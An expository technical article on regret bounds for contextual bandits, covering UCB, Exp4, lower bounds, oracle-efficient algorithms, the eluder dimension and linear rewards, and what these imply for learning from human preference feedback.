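# Regret bounds for contextual bandits and what they imply for learning from preference feedback

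## The contextual bandit problem and how regret is measured

A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which, in each round, an algorithm (the learner) sees a situation (the context), picks one of several actions and observes the reward for that action only. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, since a gambler facing a row of machines finds out only about the one he plays. Companies have used contextual bandit algorithms for news recommendation and mobile health, and theorists now also use the bandit model to study how developers train language models on human preferences.

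Suppose a system has ten candidate answers for each prompt. It shows one, and the user scores that answer between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.6, one of the other nine might have earned 0.9, but the system can only find out by trying a different answer on a similar prompt later, and that answer might be worse. Ordinary supervised learning does not have this problem, because a labelled example shows how every possible prediction would have done. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who sees how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but never how the same patient would have responded to the others, so the doctor's choices affect what data the doctor learns from.

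### The protocol and the definition of regret

Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of contexts and $K$ for the number of actions. In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$:

1. The learner observes a context $x_t$.
2. It picks an action $a_t$, possibly at random, on the basis of $x_t$ and the record of earlier rounds.
3. It observes a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, with mean $f^*(x_t, a_t)$.

The number of rounds $T$ is the horizon. The function $f^*$ is the true reward function, which stays fixed and which the learner does not know. A policy is a rule, possibly random, from contexts to actions, and the best policy $\pi^*$ picks in every context the action with the highest true mean reward. Regret adds up the shortfall against it:

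$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ f^*(x_t, \pi^*(x_t)) - f^*(x_t, a_t) \big].$$

If the best answer to a prompt is worth 0.9 on average and the system shows one worth 0.6, that round adds 0.3 to the regret. This is a demanding standard because it compares the learner with the best answer to each prompt, not with the single answer that does best overall. Regret is used in proofs and simulations, but nobody can compute it in a running system because $f^*$ is unknown.

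The formula uses mean rewards instead of the scores that users happened to give. For the simpler problem without contexts, Foster and Rakhlin note that the two versions of regret differ by a noise term of order $\sqrt{T}$. This term is harmless when regret itself grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but it would be much larger than a logarithmic bound, so logarithmic bounds only make sense when regret is measured with mean rewards.

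### What the growth rates mean

What matters most about a regret bound is how it grows with $T$. Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per round. With all constants set to 1, the usual rates look like this:

| Growth of regret | Total at T = 100 | Per round | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ (linear) | 100 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 22 | 0.22 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
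| $\sqrt{T}$ | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| $\ln T$ | 4.6 | 0.046 | 14 | 0.000014 |

Linear regret, where the average loss per round never shrinks, is surprisingly easy to get. In an example adapted from Foster and Rakhlin, a system answers one recurring prompt in one of two styles. Style A always gets a reward of 0.5. Style B gets 1 three times out of four and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.75. The system tries each style once, then always shows whichever has the higher average so far. One time in four, B gets 0 on its first showing. The system then shows A forever, so it never collects the data on B that would correct its estimate, and each of those rounds adds 0.25 to the regret. Averaged over both possible outcomes of B's first showing, the regret is at least about $T/16$, or 62,500 over a million rounds.

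The crudest fix is to show a random answer in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds. Those rounds add at most $\varepsilon T$ to the regret, and estimation errors in the remaining rounds add about $\sqrt{KT/\varepsilon}$ in total. The sum is smallest when $\varepsilon$ is near $(K/T)^{1/3}$, which gives the rate $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Algorithms that stop trying an action once the data have ruled it out achieve regret of $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can guarantee a better power of $T$ on every problem.

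"Logarithmic regret" can refer to two kinds of result. In ordinary bandits, the same algorithms also satisfy a bound of about $\ln T/\Delta$ for each inferior action, where $\Delta$ is the gap in expected reward between that action and the best one. Over a million rounds, this bound is about 140 for a gap of 0.1 but about 14,000 for a gap of 0.001, which is worse than $\sqrt{T}$. So the logarithmic rate applies to a fixed problem with clear gaps, and the worst case over all problems remains $\sqrt{T}$. The logarithmic bounds for learning with a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed starting policy need no assumption about gaps, but they apply to regret on the penalised objective.

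### Paying for contexts, or for models

The simplest way to handle contexts is to run a separate bandit algorithm for each one. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, works out the price. The textbook's derivation starts from a context $x$ that turns up $n_x$ times, for which the separate algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K n_x \ln T}$. The counts $n_x$ add up to $T$, and the sum of their square roots is largest when all contexts are equally common, so

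$$\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \sqrt{K n_x \ln T} \;\le\; \sqrt{K |\mathcal{X}| T \ln T}.$$

With 10 actions, 100 contexts and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 32,000, or 0.03 per round, ignoring the logarithmic factor. With 100,000 contexts, it is a million, which guarantees nothing because it equals the number of rounds. Each context then appears ten times on average, just often enough to try every action once. The problem is worse for a system that answers free-form prompts, because most prompts never recur word for word. *Contextual Bandits with Cross-learning* (2018) proves that, with enough contexts, no algorithm achieves sublinear regret, even when the contexts are drawn at random from a known distribution.

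The learner therefore has to apply what it learns in one context to others, which requires an assumption about how rewards in different contexts are related. A mild assumption is smoothness. Suppose each context is a number between 0 and 1, and moving the context by some distance changes an action's mean reward by at most $L$ times that distance. The learner can then round contexts to a grid and run one bandit per grid point. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but requires more bandits. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* shows that choosing the grid spacing to balance these effects gives regret of order $T^{2/3}(LK \ln T)^{1/3}$.

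Most of the theory uses a more flexible setup, in which the learner fits a reward model from a function class $\mathcal{F}$ of $N$ candidates. Realizability is the assumption that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true reward function $f^*$. Under realizability, according to Foster and Rakhlin, the best guarantee of this type is of order $\sqrt{KT \log N}$, which does not depend on the number of contexts.

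Why the logarithm? After $n$ independent observations, the measured error of any one model differs from its true error by more than $u$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nu^2}$. For $N$ models together the chance that at least one measurement is off by that much is at most $N$ times as large. To push it below $\delta$, the learner needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2u^2}$$

observations. With $u = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 2,400 for a thousand models and about 5,200 for a billion. (A bandit's data are not independent, because earlier choices influence later ones, but the proofs use a version of the inequality that allows for this and keeps the logarithm.)

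The regret bound has to depend on both $K$ and the logarithm of $N$. *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards* (2012) proves a matching lower bound. For every $N$ and $K$, provided $T$ is at least $\ln N/\ln K$, there is a realizable class of at most $N$ models on which a given algorithm has expected regret of order at least $\sqrt{KT \ln N / \ln K}$. The construction starts from all $K^M$ ways of assigning one of $K$ actions to each of $M$ contexts. For a class of that size, $\ln N/\ln K$ is exactly $M$, so the lower bound becomes $\sqrt{KMT}$. This is the regret of running a separate bandit for each context, which the class cannot improve on because it rules out no assignment.

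Real model classes have continuous parameters, so they have infinitely many members. The bounds then replace $N$ with a covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a chosen small distance of one of them. For rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, with weights of length at most 1, Foster and Rakhlin replace $\log N$ with about $d \log(1 + 2T)$. With ten features and a million rounds, this is about 145, the same as for a finite class with $e^{145}$ members. The term depends mainly on the number of features and hardly at all on how finely the weights are divided.

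### Where the contexts come from, and what the learner competes with

Theorems differ in what they assume about the sequence of contexts. In the random (or stochastic) setting, each context is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In the adversarial setting, the sequence is arbitrary and may depend on the learner's past behaviour. Foster and Rakhlin allow arbitrary contexts but keep the reward function fixed. This covers, for instance, users who change what they ask after seeing what the system does well.

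Learning is easier when contexts are random, because past prompts are then a fair sample of future ones, and a model that fits the past will on average fit the future. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) uses this property in an algorithm that reaches the optimal regret while refitting its reward model only on the order of $\log T$ times, with any standard regression method. The same reasoning fails for an arbitrary sequence of contexts, because the next prompt may be of a kind on which the models that fit the past still give different predictions.

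Regret can also be measured against either of two benchmarks. The first is the best policy in a fixed class, which requires no assumption about rewards. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) defines contextual regret this way. The second is the best policy under the true reward function, as in the formula above. The two regrets can differ greatly. Suppose the class contains only two policies, "always answer briefly" and "always answer at length", and each gives the right length for half of the prompts. If the right length earns reward 1 and the wrong one earns 0, both policies average 0.5 per round. A learner that settles on either has no regret against the class, but regret of $T/2$ against the best policy under the true reward.

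Realizability, the assumption that the true reward function is among the candidate reward models, closes this gap. In *Beyond UCB* (2020), each candidate induces a policy that picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Under realizability, the best policy overall is one of these policies, so the two benchmarks coincide. Without it, the answers may be poor even when regret against the class is small.

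### From regret to the number of samples

Someone who trains a model usually cares more about the final policy than about the reward lost during training. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its expected reward on a new context is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's. When contexts are random, a regret bound yields such a policy by a short argument.

Suppose the learner runs for $T$ rounds and keeps the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ that it used. Each $\pi_t$ depends only on earlier rounds and $x_t$ is a fresh draw, so the expected regret in round $t$ equals the shortfall of $\pi_t$ on a new context. A policy picked uniformly at random from these $T$ therefore has an expected shortfall equal to their average, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$.

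With regret $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ stands for whatever measure of complexity the bound contains, the average is $\sqrt{d/T}$. This falls to $\varepsilon$ once

$$T = \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With regret $d \ln T$ the condition is $d \ln T / T \le \varepsilon$, which holds from about $T = (d/\varepsilon)\ln(d/\varepsilon)$ onwards, up to lower-order terms. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the square-root bound requires 100,000 rounds and the logarithmic one about 9,100. If $\varepsilon$ is ten times smaller, the figures are 10 million and about 117,000. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this conversion to turn its logarithmic regret bound into a sample requirement of order $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in an earlier analysis of the same kind of problem.

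The conversion does not work in reverse, because a learner that answers at random in every round may end up with an excellent policy even though its users got poor answers throughout.

### Preference training as a contextual bandit

In language models, the prompt is the context, the complete response is the action and the model is the policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Prompts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. For each prompt the learner obtains two responses, and a rater says which is better, since people find it easier to compare answers than to score them. The objective is reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a fixed starting point, the reference policy, which is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In the paper's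 algorithm, one response comes from the policy being trained and the other from the reference policy. Regret counts only the response from the policy being trained, although a user who sees both also has to read the one from the reference policy.

Regret applies to the online version of this problem, in which the policy changes between rounds and so influences which responses get compared. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines the offline version as learning from a fixed set of comparisons between responses that the reference policy generated. The natural measure there is the number of comparisons needed to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy.

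A comparison carries less information than a score, but in a special case learning from either is the same problem. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) includes a construction in which every response is compared with one fixed baseline response, and its probability of winning is one half plus a term linear in its features. Each outcome is then a noisy observation of a linear reward, so the task is exactly a linear contextual bandit. Raters' deviations from the ideal judgement distort the mean reward. The equivalence is no longer exact under the more common Bradley–Terry model, which passes the reward difference through an S-shaped curve.

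Language models fit the contextual bandit setting less well because they have so many possible actions. There are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000, so any bound with a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ is vacuous. Useful bounds for language models must use what different responses have in common, as Foster and Rakhlin do when they assume linear rewards and replace $K$ with the number of features.

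## Regret against a fixed set of actions or policies

The $\sqrt{T}$ rate already appears in the simplest version of the problem, with $K$ actions and no context, where the learner competes with the single best action. The running example below uses $K = 10$ and $T = 100{,}000$, and its figures omit constants and logarithmic factors unless noted.

### The price of exploring uniformly

In the example of the two answer styles, a greedy learner could get stuck on the worse style forever. Foster and Rakhlin trace this failure to partial feedback. If the learner saw the reward of every action in every round, it would correct its estimate for the neglected action, and greedy choice would work.

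Uniform exploration, which takes a random action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds, avoids this but has regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. By round $t$, each action has had about $\varepsilon t/K$ random trials, so its average reward is off by about $\sqrt{K/(\varepsilon t)}$. If the averages are off by at most $u$, a greedy choice loses at most $2u$, since the best action can look worse than it is by $u$ and the chosen one better by $u$. Over all rounds these losses add up to order $\sqrt{KT/\varepsilon}$, which matches the loss of order $\varepsilon T$ from the random rounds when $\varepsilon = (K/T)^{1/3}$.

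In the running example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.046 and the bound is about 4,600. Most of the wasted exploration comes late, because in the second half of the run the learner still tries each of the ten actions at random about 230 times, including those already known to be bad from hundreds of earlier trials. Exploring only at the start and then committing to the action that looks best gives the same regret rate.

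### Confidence intervals and the square root

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm explores an action only while that action might still be the best. For each action it keeps an interval around the average reward. After $n$ trials the interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2KT^2/\delta)}{n}}$$

to either side, which is wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals contain the true means in every round. UCB then picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end.

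The proof has two steps. The first bounds the regret of a round by the width of one interval. Write $U_t$ and $L_t$ for the upper and lower ends, $a^*$ for the best action and $a_t$ for the chosen one. Then

$$f^*(a^*) \le U_t(a^*) \le U_t(a_t) \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(a_t) \ge L_t(a_t),$$

so the shortfall is at most $U_t(a_t) - L_t(a_t)$. If the chosen action has the interval from 0.55 to 0.80, the learner loses at most 0.25, whichever action is really the best.

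The second step is to add up the interval widths over all rounds. A round can add much regret only if the chosen action has a wide interval, but choosing the action narrows its interval. Because the error of an average falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, an action with $n_a$ plays contributes about $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n_a}$, which is at most $2\sqrt{n_a}$. The plays add up to $T$, so the sum of $\sqrt{n_a}$ over the $K$ actions is largest when each action gets $T/K$ plays, which gives $\sqrt{KT}$.

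For the running example, $\sqrt{KT}$ is 1,000, compared with 4,600 for uniform exploration. These figures compare growth rates and do not predict actual losses. With the constants from the proof and $\delta = 0.01$, the UCB bound is about 31,000, or 0.31 per round. Similar constants would also raise the bound for uniform exploration.

### Arms too close to tell apart

For every algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least a constant times $\sqrt{KT}$. Foster and Rakhlin prove this using rewards with Gaussian noise of variance 1. In their baseline problem, action 1 has mean reward $\Delta$ and all others have mean 0.

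With $\Delta = 0.005$, any algorithm that plays action 1 in fewer than half of the 100,000 rounds has regret of at least 250. Otherwise the other nine actions share at most 50,000 rounds, so at least one of them, say action 7, gets no more than about 5,600 on average. Raising the mean of action 7 to 0.01 makes it the best action, but the average of 5,600 such rewards has a standard error of 0.013, which is larger than the change. The algorithm therefore gets nearly the same data as before and cannot behave very differently. It still avoids action 7 in a large share of the rounds, and each of those rounds adds at least 0.005 to the regret. The regret is therefore in the hundreds on at least one of the two problems.

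The same argument works for any $K$ and $T$ with a gap proportional to $\sqrt{K/T}$. A much smaller gap would be harder to detect but would add too little regret per round to matter, while the algorithm would detect a much larger one early. With a gap of order $\sqrt{K/T}$, the algorithm can keep making the mistake for the whole run, which adds up to regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ over $T$ rounds.

### Logarithmic regret for a fixed gap

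The same intervals explain the gap-dependent logarithmic bound. Write $\Delta_a$ for the gap between the best action and an inferior action $a$. UCB stops choosing the inferior action once its interval is narrower than the gap, which takes of the order of $\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ plays. Each play costs $\Delta_a$, so the total is

$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a > 0} \frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a}.$$

This does not contradict the lower bound, because regret can also never exceed the gap times the number of rounds. Suppose all nine inferior actions in the running example have the same gap:

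| Gap | Gap-dependent bound | Gap × number of rounds | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 | 50,000 | 210 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.032 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |

The largest value in the last column, 3,200, is $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ up to rounding and a small constant. It occurs at a gap that shrinks as $T$ grows, so each horizon has a different hardest problem. A worst-case logarithmic bound would have to hold for every gap with the same constant, and the lower bound rules that out for plain reward.

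### From actions to policies: Exp4

Now suppose the learner sees contexts again and competes with the best of $N$ given policies. A single observed reward is evidence about every policy that would have chosen the same action. Running UCB with each policy treated as a separate action ignores this and wastes data. With a million policies, $\sqrt{NT}$ is about 316,000 in the running example, more than the number of rounds.

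Exp4, which Auer and colleagues introduced in 2002, uses this overlap. It works with losses, meaning 1 minus the reward, and starts by giving each policy a weight of $1/N$. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner sees the context $x_t$ and looks up which action each policy recommends.
2. It sets the probability $p_t(a)$ of each action to the total weight of the policies that recommend it, and draws $a_t$ from these probabilities.
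3. It observes the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$ and forms an estimate for every action: $\hat\ell_t(a) = \ell_t(a)/p_t(a)$ for the action it played and 0 for the rest.
4. It multiplies the weight of each policy $\pi$ by $\exp(-\lambda\,\hat\ell_t(\pi(x_t)))$, where $\lambda$ is a learning rate, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

Dividing by the probability in step 3 is called importance weighting. If an action has probability 0.2 and loss 0.6, its estimated loss is 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. The estimate is correct on average for every action with positive probability, so each policy's total estimated loss is also correct on average, even though the learner follows only one recommendation per round.

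The price is noise, since rare actions produce very large estimates. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, a 2012 survey, works out how much this matters. The regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,KT.$$

The first term is the regret from moving the weight from $N$ policies to the best one. The second comes from the squared estimates. Averaged over the policies' weights, the squared estimate in a round is $\ell_t(a_t)^2/p_t(a_t)$. In expectation, $p_t(a)$ cancels, leaving the sum of $\ell_t(a)^2$ over actions, which is at most $K$. The bound therefore depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln N/(KT)}$ gives regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln N}$, which for a million policies is about 5,300, including the constant factor.

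*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a cruder proof and an improved one. The cruder proof adds uniform exploration with probability $\gamma$, so that no estimate exceeds $K/\gamma$, and then uses that maximum throughout. Balancing the resulting terms gives a regret bound that grows as $T^{2/3}$. The improved proof recovers $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$ by using the fact that the largest estimates are also the rarest. It also shows that the extra exploration is unnecessary, since every policy keeps some weight anyway.

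The Exp4 bound requires no assumption about where the losses come from, so they may be adversarial. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of spam filtering, where spammers deliberately change their messages to get past the filter.

For random contexts and two actions, the 2012 survey also covers infinite policy classes with a finite VC dimension $d$, the largest number of contexts that the policies can label in every possible way. The learner first acts at random for on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. It then keeps one policy for each distinct pattern of recommendations on the contexts it has seen and runs a version of Exp4 on this finite list. Its regret is also of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as in supervised learning, where the learner sees the loss of both actions.

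### Realizability does not improve the worst case

Assuming realizability can improve at most slightly on the worst-case regret of Exp4, which needs no reward model. *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards* shows this with a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N/\ln K}$ that holds under realizability. The proof repeats the near-tie argument in each of $M$ separate contexts, where one hidden action has an expected reward slightly above 1/2 and the others have an expected reward of exactly 1/2. A context that comes up about $T/M$ times then adds regret of order $\sqrt{KT/M}$.

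With ten actions and a million models, $M$ is 6 and the lower bound is about 2,400, while $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$ is about 3,700. The ratio is $\sqrt{\ln K}$, about 1.5, and realizability could reduce regret by at most this factor, apart from constants.

In favourable cases it saves far more. The same paper shows that for any set of policies that contains the best one, there is a set of reward models that induces the same policies and allows regret of order $\ln(N/\delta)$, with no dependence on $K$ or $T$. In that construction every wrong model mispredicts the reward of every action by a clear margin, so any action the learner plays provides evidence against all of them. The constant is so large that the proof allows about 18 million rounds for eliminating the wrong models when $N$ is a million and $\delta$ is 0.01. Still, the contrast shows that two model classes with identical policies can differ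 greatly in difficulty. Bounds based only on $N$ don't reflect this difference, but methods that use confidence sets for whole reward models can take advantage of it.

### Replacing the list of policies with an optimisation routine

Exp4 stores one weight per policy. The class of all rules that assign one of 10 actions to each of 100 contexts has $10^{100}$ policies, so no computer can hold the weights. The regret bound is still useful, at about 15,000 over 100,000 rounds, because it depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only 230.

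Supervised learning algorithms can search such classes without listing every member. The corresponding tool for contextual bandits is an optimisation oracle, a routine that takes a list of contexts with a loss for each action and finds the lowest total loss that any policy in the class achieves. (Regression oracles, which fit reward models instead, rely on realizability.) The question is whether a learner that accesses the class only through an optimisation oracle can match the regret of Exp4.

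An optimisation oracle is enough when contexts and losses are drawn together from one fixed distribution. For this setting, Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, credit Langford and Zhang with a $T^{2/3}$ bound in 2007 and Agarwal and colleagues with the optimal $\sqrt{T}$ rate in 2014. When both contexts and losses are adversarial, an oracle is not enough in general, a result that Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, attribute to Hazan and Koren in 2016. Most later work has therefore studied random contexts with adversarial losses. An example would be a system whose users keep asking the same mix of questions while their idea of a good answer changes.

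In this setting Rakhlin and Sridharan obtained $T^{3/4}$ in 2016. The same year, *Improved Regret Bounds for Oracle-Based Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2016) lowered the exponent to 2/3. Banihashem, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *An Improved Relaxation for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, then reduced the dependence on the number of actions. All three methods need to know the distribution of contexts or to draw extra samples from it. Buzaglo and Hazan removed that requirement in October 2026 but kept the exponent 2/3. In November 2026 Banihashem and Hajiaghayi reached $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. The table gives the bounds without logarithms of $T$, and their values for $K = 10$, $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $T = 100{,}000$:

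| Result | Regret | Example | Needs access to the context distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhlin and Sridharan | $T^{3/4}K^{1/2}(\ln N)^{1/4}$ | 34,000 | Yes |
| *Improved Regret Bounds for Oracle-Based Adversarial Contextual Bandits* | $(KT)^{2/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}$ | 24,000 | Yes |
| Banihashem and colleagues | $T^{2/3}(K\ln N)^{1/3}$ | 11,000 | Yes |
| Buzaglo and Hazan | $(KT)^{2/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}$ | 24,000 | No |
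| Banihashem and Hajiaghayi | $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$ | 3,700 | Yes |

The two 2026 methods replace the weights of Exp4 with random noise. The learner adds noise to the recorded losses and uses the oracle to find the action that the best policy on the noisy record would take. The noise randomizes the choice among policies with similar recorded losses, much as Exp4 would divide weight among them, but the learner doesn't have to list the policies. Buzaglo and Hazan attach the noise to contexts the learner has already seen and learn only from rounds with a uniformly random action, which leads to the exponent 2/3. For the example in the table, their formula sets the exploration probability to 1, so the algorithm would choose every action at random. Their guarantee becomes informative only at longer horizons.

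Banihashem and Hajiaghayi's algorithm learns from every round, so it has to handle the huge loss estimates that rare actions produce. A single such estimate could change which policy looks best. Adding more noise would hide this effect but would also increase regret. The algorithm therefore chooses a separate noise level for each action in each context, by minimising a convex function of the data so far. Banihashem and Hajiaghayi worked out the proof in long exchanges with OpenAI's Astra model and formalised the main theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

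The theorem has three conditions besides random contexts. An adversary must fix all the loss functions before the first round, so they cannot depend on what the learner does, though Buzaglo and Hazan allow losses that depend on earlier rounds. The learner must be able to draw extra contexts from the same distribution, which should be easy for a company with a large store of past prompts. The oracle must return the exact minimum, but practical training methods for large models only approximate it.

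The full bound is a constant times $\sqrt{KT\ln(2N)}\,\ln(2KT)$. In the example, the last logarithm is 14.5, which raises the figure from 3,800 to about 55,000. Ignoring constants, the new bound falls below the 2023 bound only after tens of billions of rounds. The running time is polynomial in $T$, $K$ and $\ln N$, but the settings in the proof require about $10^{24}$ simulated trials in each round of the example. The result settles how fast regret has to grow in this setting, but a usable algorithm with that rate would need to choose the noise and estimate the action probabilities with far less computation.

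## Optimistic exploration and the eluder dimension

UCB narrows its confidence intervals by averaging rewards from repeated plays of the same action, but most free-form prompts never recur, so this averaging isn't possible for them. Optimistic algorithms for contextual bandits instead keep every reward model in the function class that still fits the data. The learner then picks the action with the highest reward that any of these models predicts.

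### Confidence sets from least squares

The average of $n$ rewards minimizes the total squared error, and moving a distance $u$ from the average raises that error by $nu^2$. The interval of half-width $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ around the average is therefore the set of numbers whose total squared error is within $\beta^2$ of the minimum.

This description also works for functions. In the version that Foster and Rakhlin present, the learner enters round $t$ with the set

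$$\mathcal{F}_t = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \sum_{i<t} (f(x_i,a_i) - r_i)^2 \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{i<t} (g(x_i,a_i) - r_i)^2 + \beta^2 \Big\},$$

where $\beta^2 = 8\ln(N/\delta)$. With a million models and $\delta = 0.01$, $\beta^2$ is about 147. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains the true function $f^*$ in every round, and each member $f$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i<t} (f(x_i,a_i) - f^*(x_i,a_i))^2 \le 4\beta^2.$$

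The allowance $\beta^2$ does not have to grow with the number of rounds. Each round adds a random amount to the squared error of $f$ minus that of $f^*$, with mean $(f - f^*)^2$ and variance at most four times that mean. The noise in the total therefore grows only like the square root of the sum of these means. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the total squared error of a wrong model is below that of $f^*$ by at most a constant times $\ln(1/\delta)$, however many rounds there are. A union bound over all $N$ models replaces this with $\ln(N/\delta)$.

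$U_t(x, a)$ and $L_t(x, a)$ are the highest and lowest predictions of any model in $\mathcal{F}_t$ for action $a$ in context $x$. The learner picks the action with the highest $U_t(x_t, a)$. As long as $f^*$ is in $\mathcal{F}_t$, the regret of round $t$ is at most the width $w_t = U_t(x_t,a_t) - L_t(x_t,a_t)$, by the same argument as for UCB, so total regret is at most the sum of the widths.

Nothing so far ensures that the widths shrink. The remaining models must be close to $f^*$ on the context-action pairs the learner has already tried, but the width is measured at the pair it will try next.

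### From surprises to regret

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to relate past pairs to new ones. Zhao and colleagues define it through the uncertainty of a context-action pair,

$$u_t(x,a) = \sup_{f_1, f_2 \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{|f_1(x,a) - f_2(x,a)|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_{i<t} (f_1(x_i,a_i) - f_2(x_i,a_i))^2}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The uncertainty is large if two models can differ a lot on the new pair after agreeing on the old ones. Take $\lambda = 1$ and two models that differ by 0.5 on the new pair. If they have agreed on all past pairs, the ratio is 0.5. If they have also differed by 0.5 on 24 past pairs, it falls to 0.19, because the data can already tell them apart.

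The eluder dimension is the largest total of squared uncertainties that any sequence of $T$ pairs can produce:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}} = \sup_{(x_1,a_1), \dots, (x_T,a_T)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(1,\, u_t(x_t,a_t)^2\big).$$

For a threshold $\varepsilon$, Russo and Van Roy's original eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, at every step, some model is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth on all earlier pairs combined (in root total squared error) but misses by more than $\varepsilon$ on the next pair. The summed version also accounts for the size of each miss.

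The regret bound now takes three steps. Choose two models in $\mathcal{F}_t$ that differ by the full width $w_t$ on the chosen pair. Each is within $2\beta$ of $f^*$ on the past data, so their squared differences there add up to at most $16\beta^2$. By the definition of uncertainty, $w_t \le u_t\sqrt{\lambda + 16\beta^2}$. Since $w_t$ is also at most 1, the same inequality holds with $\min(1, u_t)$ in place of $u_t$. Summing over rounds and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

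$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \sqrt{\lambda + 16\beta^2}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min(1, u_t) \le \sqrt{(\lambda + 16\beta^2)\, d_{\mathcal{F}}\, T}.$$

Because $\beta^2$ is proportional to $\ln(N/\delta)$, regret is of order $\sqrt{d_{\mathcal{F}}\, T \log N}$. The bound holds for any sequence of contexts and contains neither the number of contexts nor the number of actions, so it could in principle cover the $10^{470}$ possible responses of a language model. How useful it is there depends on the size of $d_{\mathcal{F}}$.

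### Linear rewards

The answer is favourable for linear models. Suppose $f(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a)$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ known features and both the features and the weights $\theta$ have length at most 1. Two weight vectors then differ by at most 2 in length, so with $\lambda = 4$ the uncertainty of a pair is at most

$$\|\phi\|_{V_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{\phi^\top V_t^{-1} \phi}, \qquad V_t = I + \sum_{i<t} \phi(x_i,a_i)\phi(x_i,a_i)^\top.$$

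The matrix $V_t$ records how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space, and the norm is large in directions with little data. LinUCB adds a multiple of this norm to the predicted reward and picks the action with the highest sum. If the features only identify the action, the norm for an action played $n$ times is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, and LinUCB reduces to ordinary UCB.

A response might have two features, one for how much explanation it contains and one for how much example code. After 99 responses of pure explanation, each with feature vector $(1,0)$, the matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Another such response has uncertainty 0.1, while a response of pure code, $(0,1)$, has uncertainty 1. If the bonus equals the uncertainty and the current estimates are 0.6 for explanation and 0 for code, the optimistic scores are 0.7 and 1, so the learner tries the code.

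Trying a mixture, $(0.6, 0.8)$, would also have helped. Its uncertainty is 0.80, and showing one such response lowers the uncertainty of pure code from 1 to 0.78, even though the learner has never shown a pure code response. A learner with a linear model therefore doesn't have to explore each action separately.

To bound the total, Foster and Rakhlin track the determinant of $V_t$, which starts at 1. A pair with squared norm $s$ multiplies it by $1 + s$, so every surprise leaves a permanent mark. But $T$ feature vectors of length at most 1 cannot raise the determinant above $(1 + T/d)^d$. Since $s \le 2\ln(1+s)$ for $s$ between 0 and 1, taking logarithms gives

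$$d_{\mathcal{F}} \le 2d \ln(1 + T/d).$$

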